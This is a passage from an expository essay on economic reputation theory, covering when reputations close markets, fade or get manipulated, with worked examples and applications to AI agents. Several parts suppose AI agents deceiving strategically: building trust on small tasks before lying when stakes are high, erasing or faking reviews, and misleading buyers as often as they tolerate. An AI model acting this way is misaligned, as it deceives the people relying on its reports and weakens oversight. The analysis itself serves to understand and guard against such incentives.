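Motorists can foresee that at 64% suspicion, an ordinary mechanic would give every car a tune-up, which is as bad for them as replacing every engine. So they don't hire her. A mechanic at 47% would then lose her business after one more replacement, so she also avoids replacing engines, and motorists don't hire her either. The same reasoning applies at 31%, 18% and 10%, so even the first motorist doesn't hire her. A smaller initial suspicion only adds steps, so any positive probability of a crook closes the market if the mechanic is patient enough.

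The tune-up would be a clear case of manipulation. The mechanic would tell one motorist that a tune-up is enough, when it isn't, to show later motorists, correctly, that she isn't a crook. She would do this only because she cares about the future, and in a single round she would make the right repair. An AI agent that recommends security upgrades could face the same pressure if its clients saw how often it recommended expensive ones but not which were necessary.

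Experimental evidence suggests that people respond to this incentive. *Doing Bad to Look Good*, by Soraperra, Suvorov and colleagues, reports an experiment on expert services in which some people behaved badly in the short run when a good image could raise their earnings in later interactions. The wish to look good did not by itself make people behave badly.

### What closes the market and what keeps it open

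The mechanic's problem can arise in many other settings. Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, identified the conditions that produce it:

- Customers can stay away, and when they do, later customers learn nothing about the agent.
- Every action that would make customers want to deal with the agent sometimes produces a bad sign, such as an engine replacement, that a bad type would produce more often.
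- The agent can make the bad sign less likely by doing something that customers don't want.
- Customers can do nothing worse to the agent than stay away.
- Types committed to good conduct are rare enough compared with those committed to bad conduct.

The last condition still allows for some honest types. Even a tiny chance of an honest type guarantees a patient seller a high payoff, but in the mechanic's game that chance has to be large enough relative to the chance of a crook. If motorists think a committed honest type is likely enough that they would hire the mechanic however an ordinary one would behave, she can do a single tune-up to prove she isn't a crook and then behave honestly.

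Ely and colleagues show that telling later motorists whether each car worked after the repair isn't enough to fix the problem if the mechanic's diagnosis is even rarely wrong. Motorists would need to see her full conduct, including what she found when she inspected the car. Good conduct would then no longer produce a bad sign, and an ordinary mechanic could establish herself by acting well once.

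A gift of money can also build trust. If the mechanic can give the motorist money with a repair, and a crook never does, there is an equilibrium in which an ordinary mechanic does this once and motorists trust her from then on. With the payoffs above, the gift must be at least 0.5, enough to make hiring her worthwhile even if she always does a tune-up.

Harsher punishment can also lead an agent to act well. In an example from Ely and colleagues, an agent that acts to avoid the bad sign sometimes leaves a distinctive trace. Customers respond to the trace with something worse for the agent than staying away, so the agent prefers to act well and risk the bad sign.

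Erasing old records keeps a run of bad luck from following the mechanic forever, but it may not keep the market open. *Bad Reputation under Bounded and Fading Memory* (Sperisen, 2018) found that if motorists see only a fixed number of recent rounds, the market still closes when that number is large. Bad signs cause some motorists to stay away, and their absence then discourages others. A short memory avoids this only because motorists never learn enough to change their decisions.

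Ely and Välimäki found that the loss is avoidable when customers also care about the long run. A motorist who expects to return may accept some risk now to learn about the mechanic. But repeat business isn't always enough. In *(Bad) reputation in relational contracting*, Deb, Mitchell and Pai (2022) describe a similar collapse between two long-lived players.

In one application of their model, a reader decides in each round whether to visit a news site. A capable publisher sometimes has a solid story, sometimes a risky one that may be false, and sometimes nothing worth publishing. An incapable publisher never has anything true to report. A single true story therefore proves the publisher is capable, which gives a capable publisher a reason to run risky stories as well.

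The reader never visits if false stories are so harmful that a site that always ran risky stories would not be worth visiting. This can happen even when the reader is almost certain that the publisher is capable. The result assumes that a publisher who has proved capable can expect at least some further visits. Deb and colleagues show that the relationship can work if both sides expect it to end once the publisher has proved capable, because the publisher then has no reason to take risks to prove itself. They use this result to argue that term limits can improve politicians' decisions.

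Concern for reputation can also lead an agent to tamper with its record. In an example from Ely and colleagues, a teacher gets good student evaluations 90% of the time by teaching well and 10% of the time by teaching badly. The teacher can also pay to manipulate the evaluations so that they are always good. In a single course, the teacher would teach well and leave the evaluations alone.

If a teacher gives many courses and there is a small chance that the teacher is a bad type, a run of unlucky evaluations could drive students away. A patient teacher would manipulate the evaluations to prevent this, and would then have no reason to teach well. Students foresee this and don't enrol. Buying fake reviews would have the same effect for a seller agent.

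### Acting in the right circumstances

Motorists could see the mechanic's repairs but not whether they were needed. Many reputations have this problem, because an action is often good only in certain circumstances. For example, a threat to shoot an intruder who takes another step works only if the intruder believes that stopping will prevent the shot. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1966 that "any coercive threat requires corresponding assurances".

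*Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2024) studies what an agent can achieve when others see how often it takes each action but never the circumstances. Older results guarantee the agent little in this setting, because very different behaviour can produce the same record. An agent that is attacked in half of all rounds and retaliates only then has the same record as one that retaliates at random half the time, but only the first gives others a reason not to attack.

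One example is a seafood chef. The day's fish is good half the time, and only he knows when. Diners gain 2 from good fish that he has cooked carefully, lose 1 from any other meal, and get 0 if they stay away. They see how carefully he cooked on past days but not how good the fish was.

The chef earns 2 from a diner, minus 1 if he cooks good fish carefully. His best commitment is to cook carefully only when the fish is good, which earns him 1.5 on average and diners 0.5. If he instead picked his careful days by tossing a coin, diners would lose 0.25 on average. Either way he cooks carefully on half of all days, so diners can't tell from that record which policy he follows.

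Diners can still work it out if they know how much careful cooking reduces his payoff. Suppose it reduces his payoff by 1.5 when the fish is bad. If he cooks carefully on half of all days, he does best to choose the days with good fish, since any other choice of days would leave the same record but reduce his payoff more. Luo and Wolitzky call such a strategy confound-defeating, meaning it is better for the agent than every other strategy that others would confuse with it. They prove that a patient agent can then secure its full commitment payoff, which is 1.5 for the chef.

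If careful cooking were easier with bad fish, a strategic chef would prefer to take care on days when the fish was bad. Diners would stay away, and he would earn close to 0 if they thought there was only a small chance that he was a committed chef. Similarly, a reputation for retaliation deters attacks if retaliating is relatively more attractive after an attack than after good behaviour.

The theorem also requires diners not to confuse the well-meaning committed chef with other committed types, such as one who tosses a coin. Luo and Wolitzky show that the result still holds without this requirement, as long as diners think the well-meaning type is sufficiently more likely than the types they might confuse it with.

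While motorists keep hiring her, the mechanic also does better by making the right repairs than by making the same number of each kind at random. Her reputation fails because motorists see no further repairs once they stop hiring her, whereas diners can still see the chef's care even when they don't trust him. Luo and Wolitzky give this as the reason their result differs from Ely and Välimäki's. An agent in the mechanic's position might therefore benefit from public test jobs that continue when it has no customers.

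### A small cost of lying

Luo and Wolitzky apply the same idea to advice. Suppose a third of products are good, and an agent that earns a commission on each sale knows which ones. Buyers see its past recommendations but not whether those products were good, and they buy only if the chance that a product is good is at least 1/2.

If the agent recommends only good products and buyers believe it, it sells a third of the time. It could sell almost twice as often by committing to recommend every good product and just under half of the bad ones. Slightly more than half of the products it recommended would then be good, so buyers would still follow its recommendations. Economists call this choice of how much to reveal Bayesian persuasion. It assumes the agent can commit to a rule, and Luo and Wolitzky ask whether a reputation could replace that commitment.

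If lying doesn't make the agent worse off, it could recommend the same number of products at random without changing its record or its commissions, so buyers would have no reason to think its recommendations meant anything. Suppose instead that each lie makes the agent slightly worse off, for example because it acquired a mild aversion to false statements in training. For any given number of recommendations, it then tells the fewest lies by including all the good products before any bad ones. Buyers can infer this, and a patient agent secures nearly the full persuasion payoff if buyers see some chance that it is committed to this rule.

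A slight reluctance to lie is thus enough to make buyers believe the agent, even though just under half of its recommendations are false. Buyers gain almost nothing by following its advice. Like the seller that cheats at a fixed rate, the agent misleads buyers about as often as they will tolerate.

Reputation can support full honesty when better sellers lose less by telling the truth. *Seller Reputation and Trust in Pre-Trade Communication* (Jullien and Park, 2011) models sellers who announce the quality of each item before selling it. Sellers who are better able to supply good items expect to have less bad news to disclose. In the paper's equilibrium, these sellers always tell the truth, and buyers learn each seller's type within a finite time.

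### Effects on manipulation

A counterpart that relies on an agent's reputation needs to know which reputation the agent is protecting, because different reputations can have very different effects on manipulation.

| The agent wants others to think that it | Discourages | Permits or encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Always delivers high quality | Low-quality deliveries while buyers might still believe it | Permits some cheating once the agent gives up the pretence, if buyers still expect high quality often enough |
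| Delivers high quality just over half the time | Cheating so often that buyers stop trusting it | Permits broken promises in just under half of sales |
| Carries out its threats | Bluffing | Encourages extortion and price wars, which need no false statements |
| Keeps to a price cartel | Deceiving its partners | Encourages overcharging customers and hiding the agreement from them |
| Is not a crook, when others can't see what the customer needed | Unnecessary engine replacements | Encourages denying customers repairs they need, or faking evaluations |
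| Gives useful advice, when others see only what it recommended | Recommending products at random | Permits false recommendations up to the point where buyers stop listening |

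## How fast a reputation forms

In most of the examples so far, buyers saw exactly what the seller had delivered to others. Real records often consist of reviews, which are less reliable. An honest seller sometimes gets a bad review, and a cheat often gets good ones. How fast a reputation forms then depends on how much buyers can learn from each review.

### What one review tells buyers

Suppose an honest seller gets good reviews 95% of the time and one type of cheat gets them 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a good review multiplies the odds that the seller is honest by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. A bad review multiplies them by 0.05/0.20, or 1/4.

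Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition:

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(probability of the review if honest / probability if a cheat).

With natural logarithms, the unit of evidence is called a nat. A good review adds 0.172 nats and a bad one subtracts 1.386, so one bad review cancels about eight good ones. On average, each review of an honest seller adds

0.95 × 0.172 − 0.05 × 1.386 ≈ 0.094 nats.

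This average is called the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence. If an honest seller gets each kind of review x with probability p(x), and the cheat gets it with probability q(x), the relative entropy is

d(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/q(x)].

It is never negative, and it is zero only if both sellers get the same mix of reviews.

A 1% probability that a seller is honest corresponds to log-odds of −4.6, and a 99% probability to +4.6. Moving from one to the other takes about 9.2 nats of evidence, or 98 reviews. If only one buyer in twenty leaves a review, that requires about 1,960 sales.

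Luck matters a lot even after 98 reviews. An honest seller can expect about five bad ones, and buyers would then be 99% sure that the seller is honest. If seven were bad, they would be only 79% sure.

A cheat loses a good reputation faster than an honest seller earns one. Each review of the 80% cheat provides 0.14 nats of evidence against it on average, because bad reviews provide the most evidence and the cheat gets more of them. At that rate, its reputation would fall from 99% to 1% in about 66 reviews.

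### When the cheat chooses how often to cheat

Suppose buyers give good reviews to 95% of high-quality deliveries and 20% of low-quality ones. A seller that cheats by shipping low quality in a fifth of its sales then gets good reviews on 80% of them. A strategic seller could choose a different rate of cheating, and the less it cheats, the longer buyers take to tell it from an honest seller.

| Share of sales with low quality | Good reviews | Evidence per review of an honest seller (nats) | Reviews to go from 1% to 99% | Sales, if one buyer in twenty leaves a review |
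|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 1.34 | 7 | 140 |
| 50% | 57.5% | 0.37 | 25 | 500 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.094 | 98 | 1,960 |
| 10% | 87.5% | 0.032 | 284 | 5,700 |
| 5% | 91.25% | 0.010 | 894 | 17,900 |

Halving the rate from 20% to 10%, or from 10% to 5%, roughly triples the number of reviews needed.

Buyers can also go wrong by looking for only one kind of cheat. If they compare every seller with the 80% cheat, a seller that ships low quality in 5% of sales looks more honest over time. Each of its reviews adds an average of 0.036 nats of evidence that it is honest, so after about 260 reviews buyers would be 99% sure that it never cheats. Any seller that cheats in less than about 8% of sales would pass this test in the long run.

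These subtle cheats don't stop buyers in the running example from trusting the seller, because those buyers need only a 50% chance of high quality. The cheats matter more to a buyer with more at stake. If a buyer wants a 95% chance of high quality and thinks the seller is either honest or the 80% cheat, it must be 75% sure that the seller is honest. Reaching that level from a starting belief of 1% takes about 61 reviews.

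### From evidence to a guaranteed payoff

In 1992, Fudenberg and Levine extended their guarantee for patient sellers to noisy records. Their 1989 argument, which counted surprises, does not work directly here because bad luck can lower an honest seller's reputation. Mailath and Samuelson present Olivier Gossner's simpler 2011 proof, which uses relative entropy.

Suppose buyers start out believing there is a 1% chance that the seller is the honest type, and a strategic seller delivers high quality in every round. The buyers' forecast of the whole series of reviews is a weighted average of what they expect from each type, with a weight of 1% on the honest type. They therefore assign any series of reviews at least 1% of the probability it would have if the seller were honest. The probability under the honest type is then at most 100 times the buyers' probability, so the logarithm of the ratio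 is at most 4.6 nats, however long the series is.

The expected value of that logarithm is also the sum of the buyers' expected forecasting errors in each round. If μ₀ is the initial belief in the honest type, p is the distribution of reviews for high quality and qₜ is the buyers' forecast in round t, then

Σ E[d(p‖qₜ)] ≤ −ln μ₀.

A buyer withholds trust only if it expects high quality with a probability of at most 1/2. It then expects a good review with a probability of at most 57.5%, when the true figure is 95%, an error of at least 0.37 nats. If every buyer leaves a review, buyers withhold trust in at most 4.6/0.37, or about 12, rounds on average, compared with 6 when they see quality directly. If one buyer in twenty leaves a review, the limit is about 249 rounds.

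Each untrusted round reduces the seller's average payoff by at most 2(1 − δ), so the seller is guaranteed at least

2[1 − (1 − δ)N],

where N is the limit on the average number of untrusted rounds. With a δ of 0.99, this floor is 1.75 if everyone leaves a review. If one buyer in twenty does, the floor is useless at that δ, rises above 1 only when δ is above about 0.998, and reaches 1.50 at 0.999.

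As with perfect records, the limit holds whatever other types of seller the buyers consider possible. The possibility of a cheat who is hard to tell from an honest seller makes little difference to the seller's payoff, because buyers who expect such a cheat still trust the seller.

Noise can weaken the threat of lost trust more than it weakens a reputation based on types. Mailath and Samuelson consider records in which high quality produces a good signal two-thirds of the time and low quality a third of the time. When everyone knows the seller's motives, the only equilibrium outcome is low quality in every round, because honest sellers get so many bad signals that the punishments use up all the gains from trust. With even a 1% chance of an honest type, a patient seller can still secure a payoff of nearly 2, though it may first go untrusted for up to 81 rounds on average.

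### Buyers who learn from other buyers' choices

The calculation above assumes that each buyer adds to a record everyone can read. Pei found that even a patient seller may earn no more than 1 when buyers instead see all earlier buyers' choices but few past deliveries.

The seller waits for a first buyer to trust it. This happens with a small probability r after each high-quality delivery and never after a low-quality one. With the payoffs in the running example, the seller is willing to deliver either quality if r = (1 − δ)/δ. A seller that always delivers high quality then waits an average of δ/(1 − δ) rounds for trust, which is 99 rounds when δ is 0.99 and 999 when δ is 0.999. Its average payoff is exactly 1 in both cases.

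With a δ of 0.99, a buyer refuses to trust the seller 99% of the time after high quality and every time after low quality. Later buyers therefore learn almost nothing from a single refusal, and a long run of refusals makes even an honest seller look worse. But Pei's construction requires the initial belief in the honest type to be small. In the running example, it must be below 10% if buyers see one past delivery and below about 1.2% if they see three.

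Reliable information about the current product can solve the problem, though showing buyers a few more past deliveries may not. Pei proves that a patient seller regains its guarantee if buyers sometimes receive a signal that only high quality can produce. For example, a regulator could inspect a small share of products and certify the good ones. This works even if only the current buyer notices the certificate, because later buyers can see that someone trusted the seller.

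The certificate must be impossible to forge or to attach to a low-quality product. Warnings about bad products don't restore the guarantee on their own. A buyer who already distrusts the seller would act the same way with or without a warning, so later buyers would learn nothing from that buyer's choice.

### Sellers that can erase their records

Some sellers get bad reviews deleted by paying customers or threatening to sue them. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) models a market with two types of seller. The honest type always delivers high quality and never erases anything. The opportunistic type chooses its quality each round and can then erase that round's entry from its record. Buyers see the remaining entries, but not how many are missing or how long the seller has been in business.

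Suppose erasing an entry costs less than delivering high quality, which costs the seller 1 in the running example. If buyers know that the seller is opportunistic, it delivers low quality in every round. But if they think it might be honest, it has a reason to build a long record of good deliveries, and buyers trust it more as the record grows. Once the record is long enough to convince buyers completely, the seller can cheat in every round and erase the evidence each time. If erasing costs 0.2, it then earns 2.8 a round, compared with 2 from honesty.

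Yet Pei proves that the seller's payoff from the start of the game can be close to 1, even if most sellers are honest, when sellers' expected lifespan is long enough relative to their patience. With an erasing cost of 0.2 and a δ of 0.99, the opportunistic type earns at most about 1.002.

This happens because what motivates the seller conflicts with what convinces the buyers. An opportunistic seller can always cheat and keep its present standing by erasing the resulting bad entry, so it delivers high quality only if each good entry raises its future payoff enough. Because that payoff can't rise forever, the seller would build a record of at most about 250 good entries with the numbers above.

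Buyers may need a much longer record than that. An old cheat that has erased most of its history looks like a young honest seller. If sellers typically last for a million rounds, few honest ones are young, so a short clean record is suspicious. Such records become more believable only if some opportunistic sellers cheat at the start and leave the cheating on their records. They do this only if they have almost nothing to gain from building a reputation.

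Honest sellers with the same payoffs do no better, since an opportunistic seller could always copy them. Buyers' average payoff over the life of the market is close to what it would be if they could tell the two types apart, though many early buyers miss out on the premium product.

Showing less of an honest seller's record doesn't solve the problem either. Pei considers honest sellers that commit to a disclosure rule, such as revealing only their last few deliveries. If fewer than half of all sellers are honest, no such rule raises the payoff of a sufficiently long-lived seller much above 1 in the running example. If more than half are honest, buyers would trust even a seller with no record.

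### Buyers with short memories

*Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei, 2023) finds that a record of only the last round can be enough to support a reputation. Buyers in the model see how many times the seller delivered each quality in the last K rounds, but not the order of those deliveries, what earlier buyers chose, or how long the seller has been in business.

The guarantee applies when high quality costs the seller less if the buyer trusts the seller. Good customer service, for instance, may cost less for a premium product that rarely breaks down. In the running example, high quality costs 1 with or without trust, so the guarantee doesn't apply. It would apply if the seller cared slightly about its buyers. For example, if the seller added a tenth of the buyer's payoff to its own, high quality would cost it 0.7 with trust and 0.9 without.

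Pei's proof uses a "no-back-loop" property. If the seller's last K rounds were all high quality, it is never optimal for the seller to cheat and later build up another K straight rounds of high quality.

To see why, suppose a seller did go round such a loop. It must be willing to deliver high quality when its only visible blemish is about to drop out of view, but prefer to cheat when its record is clean. In both situations, delivering high quality leaves it with a clean record and delivering low quality leaves it with one fresh blemish. Its preferences can therefore differ only because high quality costs it less in the first situation, which means buyers trust it at least as much with one blemish as with none.

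Restoring a clean record is then not worthwhile for the seller. The seller could instead start the next loop immediately, or cheat once every K rounds so that one blemish is always visible. Pei shows that at least one of these alternatives gives the seller a higher payoff than the original loop.

A strategic seller therefore cheats from a clean record at most once in its life. A buyer who sees a clean record doesn't know the seller's age, so it thinks the seller is unlikely to cheat in the current round. With δ = 0.999 and a 1% initial belief in the honest type, the chance of cheating in that round is at most about 10%. The buyer therefore trusts the seller, and the seller can secure nearly its full payoff from honesty by delivering high quality for K rounds and continuing to do so afterward.

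A short memory can also make the seller behave better. Suppose buyers require a 90% chance of high quality. If they remember nine rounds and see one low-quality delivery, they might think the seller cheats once every nine rounds. That implies an 11% chance of low quality now, so they refuse to trust the seller, which makes cheating unprofitable. If they remember ten rounds, the implied chance is 10%, which they will accept. The seller can then cheat every tenth round and keep their trust.

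Pei finds that patient sellers deliver high quality in almost every round of every equilibrium if buyers remember fewer rounds than a certain cutoff. The cutoff is ten rounds for buyers who require a 90% chance of high quality, but only two for those who require 50%, so those buyers can remember just one round. When buyers remember more rounds, more of them see each low-quality delivery, but each has less reason to expect another in the current round.

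The results still hold with a small amount of noise in the record. They can fail if buyers with long memories see the exact order of deliveries, because buyers can then treat two records with the same number of blemishes differently. They can also fail if high quality costs the seller at least as much when buyers trust the seller as when they don't. The seller may then gain by using up its reputation and rebuilding it, which gives buyers a reason to doubt even a clean record.

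### What changes with AI agents

AI agents can complete many more transactions a day than people can, so they can build a reputation sooner, though it takes just as many reviews. A shop that makes 20 sales a day needs 98 days to make the 1,960 sales in the first example, while an agent that makes 2,000 sales a day needs about one day.

Higher sales volume also makes an agent more patient from one sale to the next. Suppose an operator has a 10% chance of retiring its seller agent each month, and one buyer in twenty leaves a review. At 20 sales a month, δ is about 0.995 and the guarantee is worthless. At 20,000 sales a month, the chance of retirement between sales is about 5 in a million, and the seller can secure 1.997 out of a possible 2.

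These figures assume that each review arrives before the next sale. If reviews take a week, an agent with 2,000 sales a day makes 14,000 sales before its first review appears. Some services take much longer to judge. A client may not discover that an agent skipped a security check until an attacker gets in, perhaps a year later.

Buyer agents can share their records instantly, but a list of past purchases could leave them in the position of Pei's observational learners, while verified reports of what each seller delivered would give them real evidence. Reports from agents that run on the same model may also contain the same mistakes. Adding up the log-odds from those reports as if they were independent would then make buyers too confident.

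Software can store a seller's whole history, so a rating system would usually have a short memory only if its designer chose one. Erasing bad reviews may also become easier if a seller's agent can contact every unhappy customer and offer a refund for deleting the review. How much this erasing harms reputation depends partly on why the seller discounts the future. Pei's strongest result concerns sellers that last a long time but are relatively impatient. An agent whose operator is patient but replaces it every few months may still profit from a reputation if buyers think most sellers are honest.

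Faster trade helps least when buyers don't notice low quality. Suppose they detect only one low-quality delivery in ten and review the rest as if they were high quality. The seller that cheats in a fifth of its sales then gets 93.5% good reviews instead of 80%. Telling this seller from an honest one with 99% confidence would take about 4,600 reviews (roughly 92,000 sales) instead of 98.

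## When cheating pays despite the lost reputation

In the basic game, a seller with a δ of 0.9 stays honest because honesty is worth 20 and cheating only 12. That comparison assumes buyers notice the first low-quality delivery. Suppose instead that they have only a 10% chance of noticing each one, and keep trusting the seller until they do. Cheating in every round is then worth about 20.5 on average, slightly more than honesty.

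### Detection and deal size

Let q be the probability that buyers notice a low-quality delivery, and suppose they never trust the seller again once they have noticed one. Cheating once gains the seller 1 now. With probability q it then loses 1 in every later round, which is worth δ/(1 − δ) today. Honesty is at least as good if

1 ≤ δq/(1 − δ), which is the same as δ ≥ 1/(1 + q).

The threshold is 1/2 when buyers notice every low-quality delivery (q = 1), 0.67 when they notice half, and about 0.91 when they notice a tenth.

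Now suppose the seller gets one deal that is m times the usual size. Cheating on it gains m, but exposure still costs the seller only 1 in each later round. The seller therefore stays honest only if

m ≤ δq/(1 − δ).

| | Buyers notice every time | Half the time | A tenth of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.9 | 9 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| δ = 0.95 | 19 | 9.5 | 1.9 |
| δ = 0.99 | 99 | 49.5 | 9.9 |

The table gives the largest deal on which the seller still does better by being honest. Where the figure is below 1, the seller cheats even on ordinary sales. A buyer that knows this limit shouldn't trust the seller with a larger deal, however many small orders the seller has filled honestly.

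Large deals are less dangerous if the seller expects more of them. Suppose one sale in ten is ten times the usual size, and buyers who trust the seller trust it with those too. The average sale is then 1.9 times the usual size, so an exposed seller loses 1.9 a round. With a δ of 0.95 and a q of 0.5, the limit rises from 9.5 to about 18, which is enough to keep the seller honest on the large deals too. The seller is most tempted to cheat on a deal much bigger than any it expects to see again.

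False alarms weaken deterrence too, because they shorten an honest seller's career. If buyers wrongly condemn a high-quality delivery with probability f, the condition becomes

δ ≥ 1/(1 + q − 2f).

Suppose buyers who leave reviews give bad ones to 80% of low-quality deliveries and 5% of high-quality ones, and all buyers stop trusting the seller after one bad review. The patience threshold is about 0.59 if every buyer leaves a review, and about 0.97 if only one in twenty does. Let q be the chance that a low-quality delivery gets a bad review, and f the chance that a high-quality one does. If f is at least half of q, no amount of patience is enough, because an honest seller would lose its reputation too soon for it to be worth protecting. The noisy records in Mailath and Samuelson's example, where q is 2/3 and f is 1/3, are exactly at this limit.

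### A near end or an urgent need

When everyone can foresee the last sale, buyers have no reason to trust the seller even on the first. If only the seller knows when it will stop, it can do better, because buyers go on trusting it. Suppose its operator is about to retire it, and it values profit from later sales as much as profit now. If buyers always notice low quality, it cheats only on the last sale. If they notice a tenth of the time, it cheats on each of the last seven sales until they catch it.

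An urgent need for money increases the temptation to cheat, just as a large deal does. Suppose a seller values income now at five times income later because a bill is due today. Cheating on an ordinary sale then counts as a gain of 5, and cheating on a sale twice as large counts as 10, which exceeds the limit of 9.5 when δ is 0.95 and q is 0.5. An operator that judges its agent only on this month's revenue can create the same urgency, even in a business that expects to last for decades.

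### Telling the truth until the stakes are high

These conditions describe a seller that cheats when an opportunity happens to be large enough, but some agents may behave well in order to get such an opportunity. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a listener who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser may be a friend, who wants what the listener wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. Because the listener can judge reliability only from the adviser's actions, even an enemy may give accurate and valuable information in order to be believed later.

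An example with two yes-or-no questions shows why. A client asks an adviser both questions, with 1 at stake on the first and 10 on the second. The client gains the stake by acting on the right answer and loses it by acting on the wrong one. The adviser may be a friend or an enemy, and an enemy gains whatever the client loses and vice versa. The client is 60% sure that the adviser is a friend.

If an enemy lies about the first question, it gains 1, and the client then ignores it. If it tells the truth, it loses 1, but the client still listens to it on the second question, when 10 is at stake. Lying then brings its total to 9. The enemy does better by waiting to lie whenever the second stake is more than twice the first.

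The client may foresee all of this and still be right to follow the advice, because on the second question it has a 60% chance of gaining 10 and a 40% chance of losing 10, an average gain of 2. But the client learned nothing about the adviser's motives from the first answer, because a friend and an enemy would both have told the truth.

A more suspicious client forces the enemy to take risks earlier. If the client starts out believing there is only a 30% chance that it is dealing with a friend, it would ignore the second answer unless it had learned something from the first. In equilibrium, the enemy answers the first question truthfully with probability 3/7. A correct answer then raises the client's estimate of the chance of a friend to 50%, and the client follows the second answer one time in five, which is just often enough to make the enemy willing to wait.

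Sobel's theory supports long-term arrangements without binding contracts, but it also describes when an agent does better to "cash in on his reputation". Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who model the handling of secret intelligence sources, report that trust-building typically comes before exploitation in the equilibria of such models. A purchasing agent's thousand accurate reports on office supplies are therefore weak evidence that its advice on a takeover is honest, unless an agent planning to lie about the takeover would probably have filed an inaccurate report earlier.

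### Lies that look like mistakes

The enemy in the two-question game can lie only once, because the client finds out. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to informants whose private information is sometimes wrong. An insider or a market guru can then mislead investors repeatedly and profit by trading against them, because investors can't tell a lie from an honest mistake.

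Suppose an honest forecaster's information is right 75% of the time. A dishonest one has equally good information but reports the opposite in a fifth of its forecasts, which it chooses for their trading profits, so it is right 65% of the time. If investors are 90% sure that a forecaster is honest, one wrong forecast lowers that to about 87%, and three right ones then raise it back above 90%. If forecasters had perfect information, a single wrong forecast would lower it to zero.

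If the dishonest forecaster kept lying at this rate, it would take about 180 forecasts on average for investors' confidence in its honesty to fall from 90% to 10%. Benabou and Laroque write that such manipulation is possible "without ever being fully found out", while Mailath and Samuelson write that the informant eventually reveals its type. Both can be true, because investors' confidence approaches zero without ever reaching it.

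Benabou and Laroque argue that when truthfulness is hard to verify, restrictions on insiders' trading may be needed to keep prices informative. This remedy doesn't depend on catching lies, because an informant that can't trade on its own advice has much less reason to distort it.

### Why reputations wear off

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved in 2004 that this gradual exposure is general. Suppose buyers see only noisy reviews, and a strategic seller has a reputation for always delivering high quality. In every equilibrium, for any fixed δ, the buyers' belief that it is the honest type eventually falls towards zero. The result needs three main conditions:

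- An honest seller could receive any review, so no single review proves that a seller is strategic.
- Enough reviews would distinguish high quality from low, and the seller can likewise work out from enough observations whether buyers trust it.
- The seller would gain by cheating buyers who trust it.

Mailath and Samuelson present a later proof by contradiction from Olivier Gossner. It assumes that a strategic seller's reputation never wears off, so buyers always believe there is at least a 5% chance that the seller is the honest type. Enough reviews would let buyers tell apart any two types that behaved differently. If buyers still can't tell them apart after thousands of reviews, they must expect a strategic seller to behave almost exactly like an honest one, and so they trust the seller whatever the latest reviews say.

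The seller eventually works this out from the buyers' behaviour and can then cheat without any consequence for many rounds. With a δ of 0.9, an immediate gain of 1 outweighs any loss that starts 39 or more rounds later. With a δ of 0.99, the delay must be at least 637 rounds. Once the seller is confident of a delay that long, it will cheat. But buyers can follow the same reasoning, so they can't have expected it to keep acting like an honest seller, which contradicts the starting assumption.

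For example, suppose buyers are 90% sure that a seller is honest, and expect a strategic seller to cheat in only 1% of its sales. With the review rates used above, a bad review lowers their confidence to 88.7%. Because this drop is so small, a strategic seller would cheat more often than buyers expect. Bad reviews substantially damage a seller's reputation only if buyers think strategic sellers cheat fairly often, and a seller that does cheat that often gradually reveals that it is strategic.

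Perfect records avoid the problem because they allow equilibria in which a strategic seller always delivers high quality. Mailath and Samuelson are uneasy about relying on these equilibria, since no similar ones exist once the record contains any noise of this kind. Replacing the series of one-time buyers with a single long-lived buyer doesn't save the seller's reputation either.

### How the payoff guarantee survives

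The result that a reputation must wear off is compatible with the theorem that guarantees a patient seller a payoff of nearly 2. The theorem applies to the seller's income from its first day, with early rounds counting most. The wearing-off result holds for a fixed δ and describes the very distant future.

With a δ of 0.99, the rounds after round 500 carry less than 1% of the total weight. A seller that earned 2 a round until then and 1 a round afterwards would average about 1.99. If every buyer leaves a review and buyers initially see a 1% chance that the seller is the honest type, the seller is guaranteed an average of at least 1.75. It could average that much by earning 2 a round for 138 rounds and 1 a round after that. A more patient seller would need to keep its reputation for longer, because later rounds count for more.

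The seller's guaranteed payoff for the rest of the game also falls slowly as the reputation fades. If the belief in the honest type drops from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the guarantee falls from 1.75 to about 1.50. It reaches 1, the payoff from cheating everyone, only when the belief is below about 1 in 100 million. A lucky run of reviews can raise the belief again, though this becomes less and less likely.

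The two results can hold in the same equilibrium. In Mailath and Samuelson's example with noisy records, a sufficiently patient seller earns more than 1.75 on average, yet low quality and mistrust almost certainly become permanent at some point.

Buyers have more reason than the seller to care about this distant future. Mailath and Samuelson point out that an observer often doesn't know how old a relationship is, and that a planner may care about customers who arrive late. Someone who buys from a long-established agent doesn't benefit from its good behavior years ago, even though that behavior earned the agent most of its discounted income.

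Buyers may also learn about a seller's type from evidence unrelated to its deliveries, such as a leaked memo or, for an AI agent, a test of the underlying model. Mailath and Samuelson consider buyers who see every delivery and receive one such clue each round. Over time the clues would convince them that a strategic seller is strategic, so reputation might seem to no longer guarantee the seller anything.

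Reputation can still reward honest delivery if outside clues about the seller's motives are weak, because high-quality deliveries keep surprising buyers who expect the seller to cheat. If each clue identifies the seller's type correctly 60% of the time, the bound guarantees a very patient seller a payoff of about 1.77. The guarantee falls to about 1.02 at 70% accuracy and is worthless at roughly 78% or more. Good outside evidence about motives can therefore remove the reward that the theorem guarantees a strategic seller for imitating an honest one.

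### When every seller is tempted

In the models so far, buyers think the seller may be incapable of cheating. *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei, 2020) drops that assumption. Every type of seller would gain by cheating a trusting buyer, and the types differ only in how much high effort costs them. An earlier version (Pei, 2019) gives the example of a supplier that promises on-time delivery, then delays to save money once the client has made an investment that depends on the order. Pei's model may describe AI agents better than one with a perfectly honest type, if training makes agents less inclined to cheat but still able to.

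Suppose the seller earns 1 by cheating a trusting buyer, 1 minus the cost of effort by making a high effort, and 0 if the buyer walks away. A buyer gains 1 from high effort and loses 1 from low effort, so it trusts the seller only if it thinks high effort is at least 50% likely. Buyers think the seller's cost of effort could be 0.2, 0.6 or 0.9.

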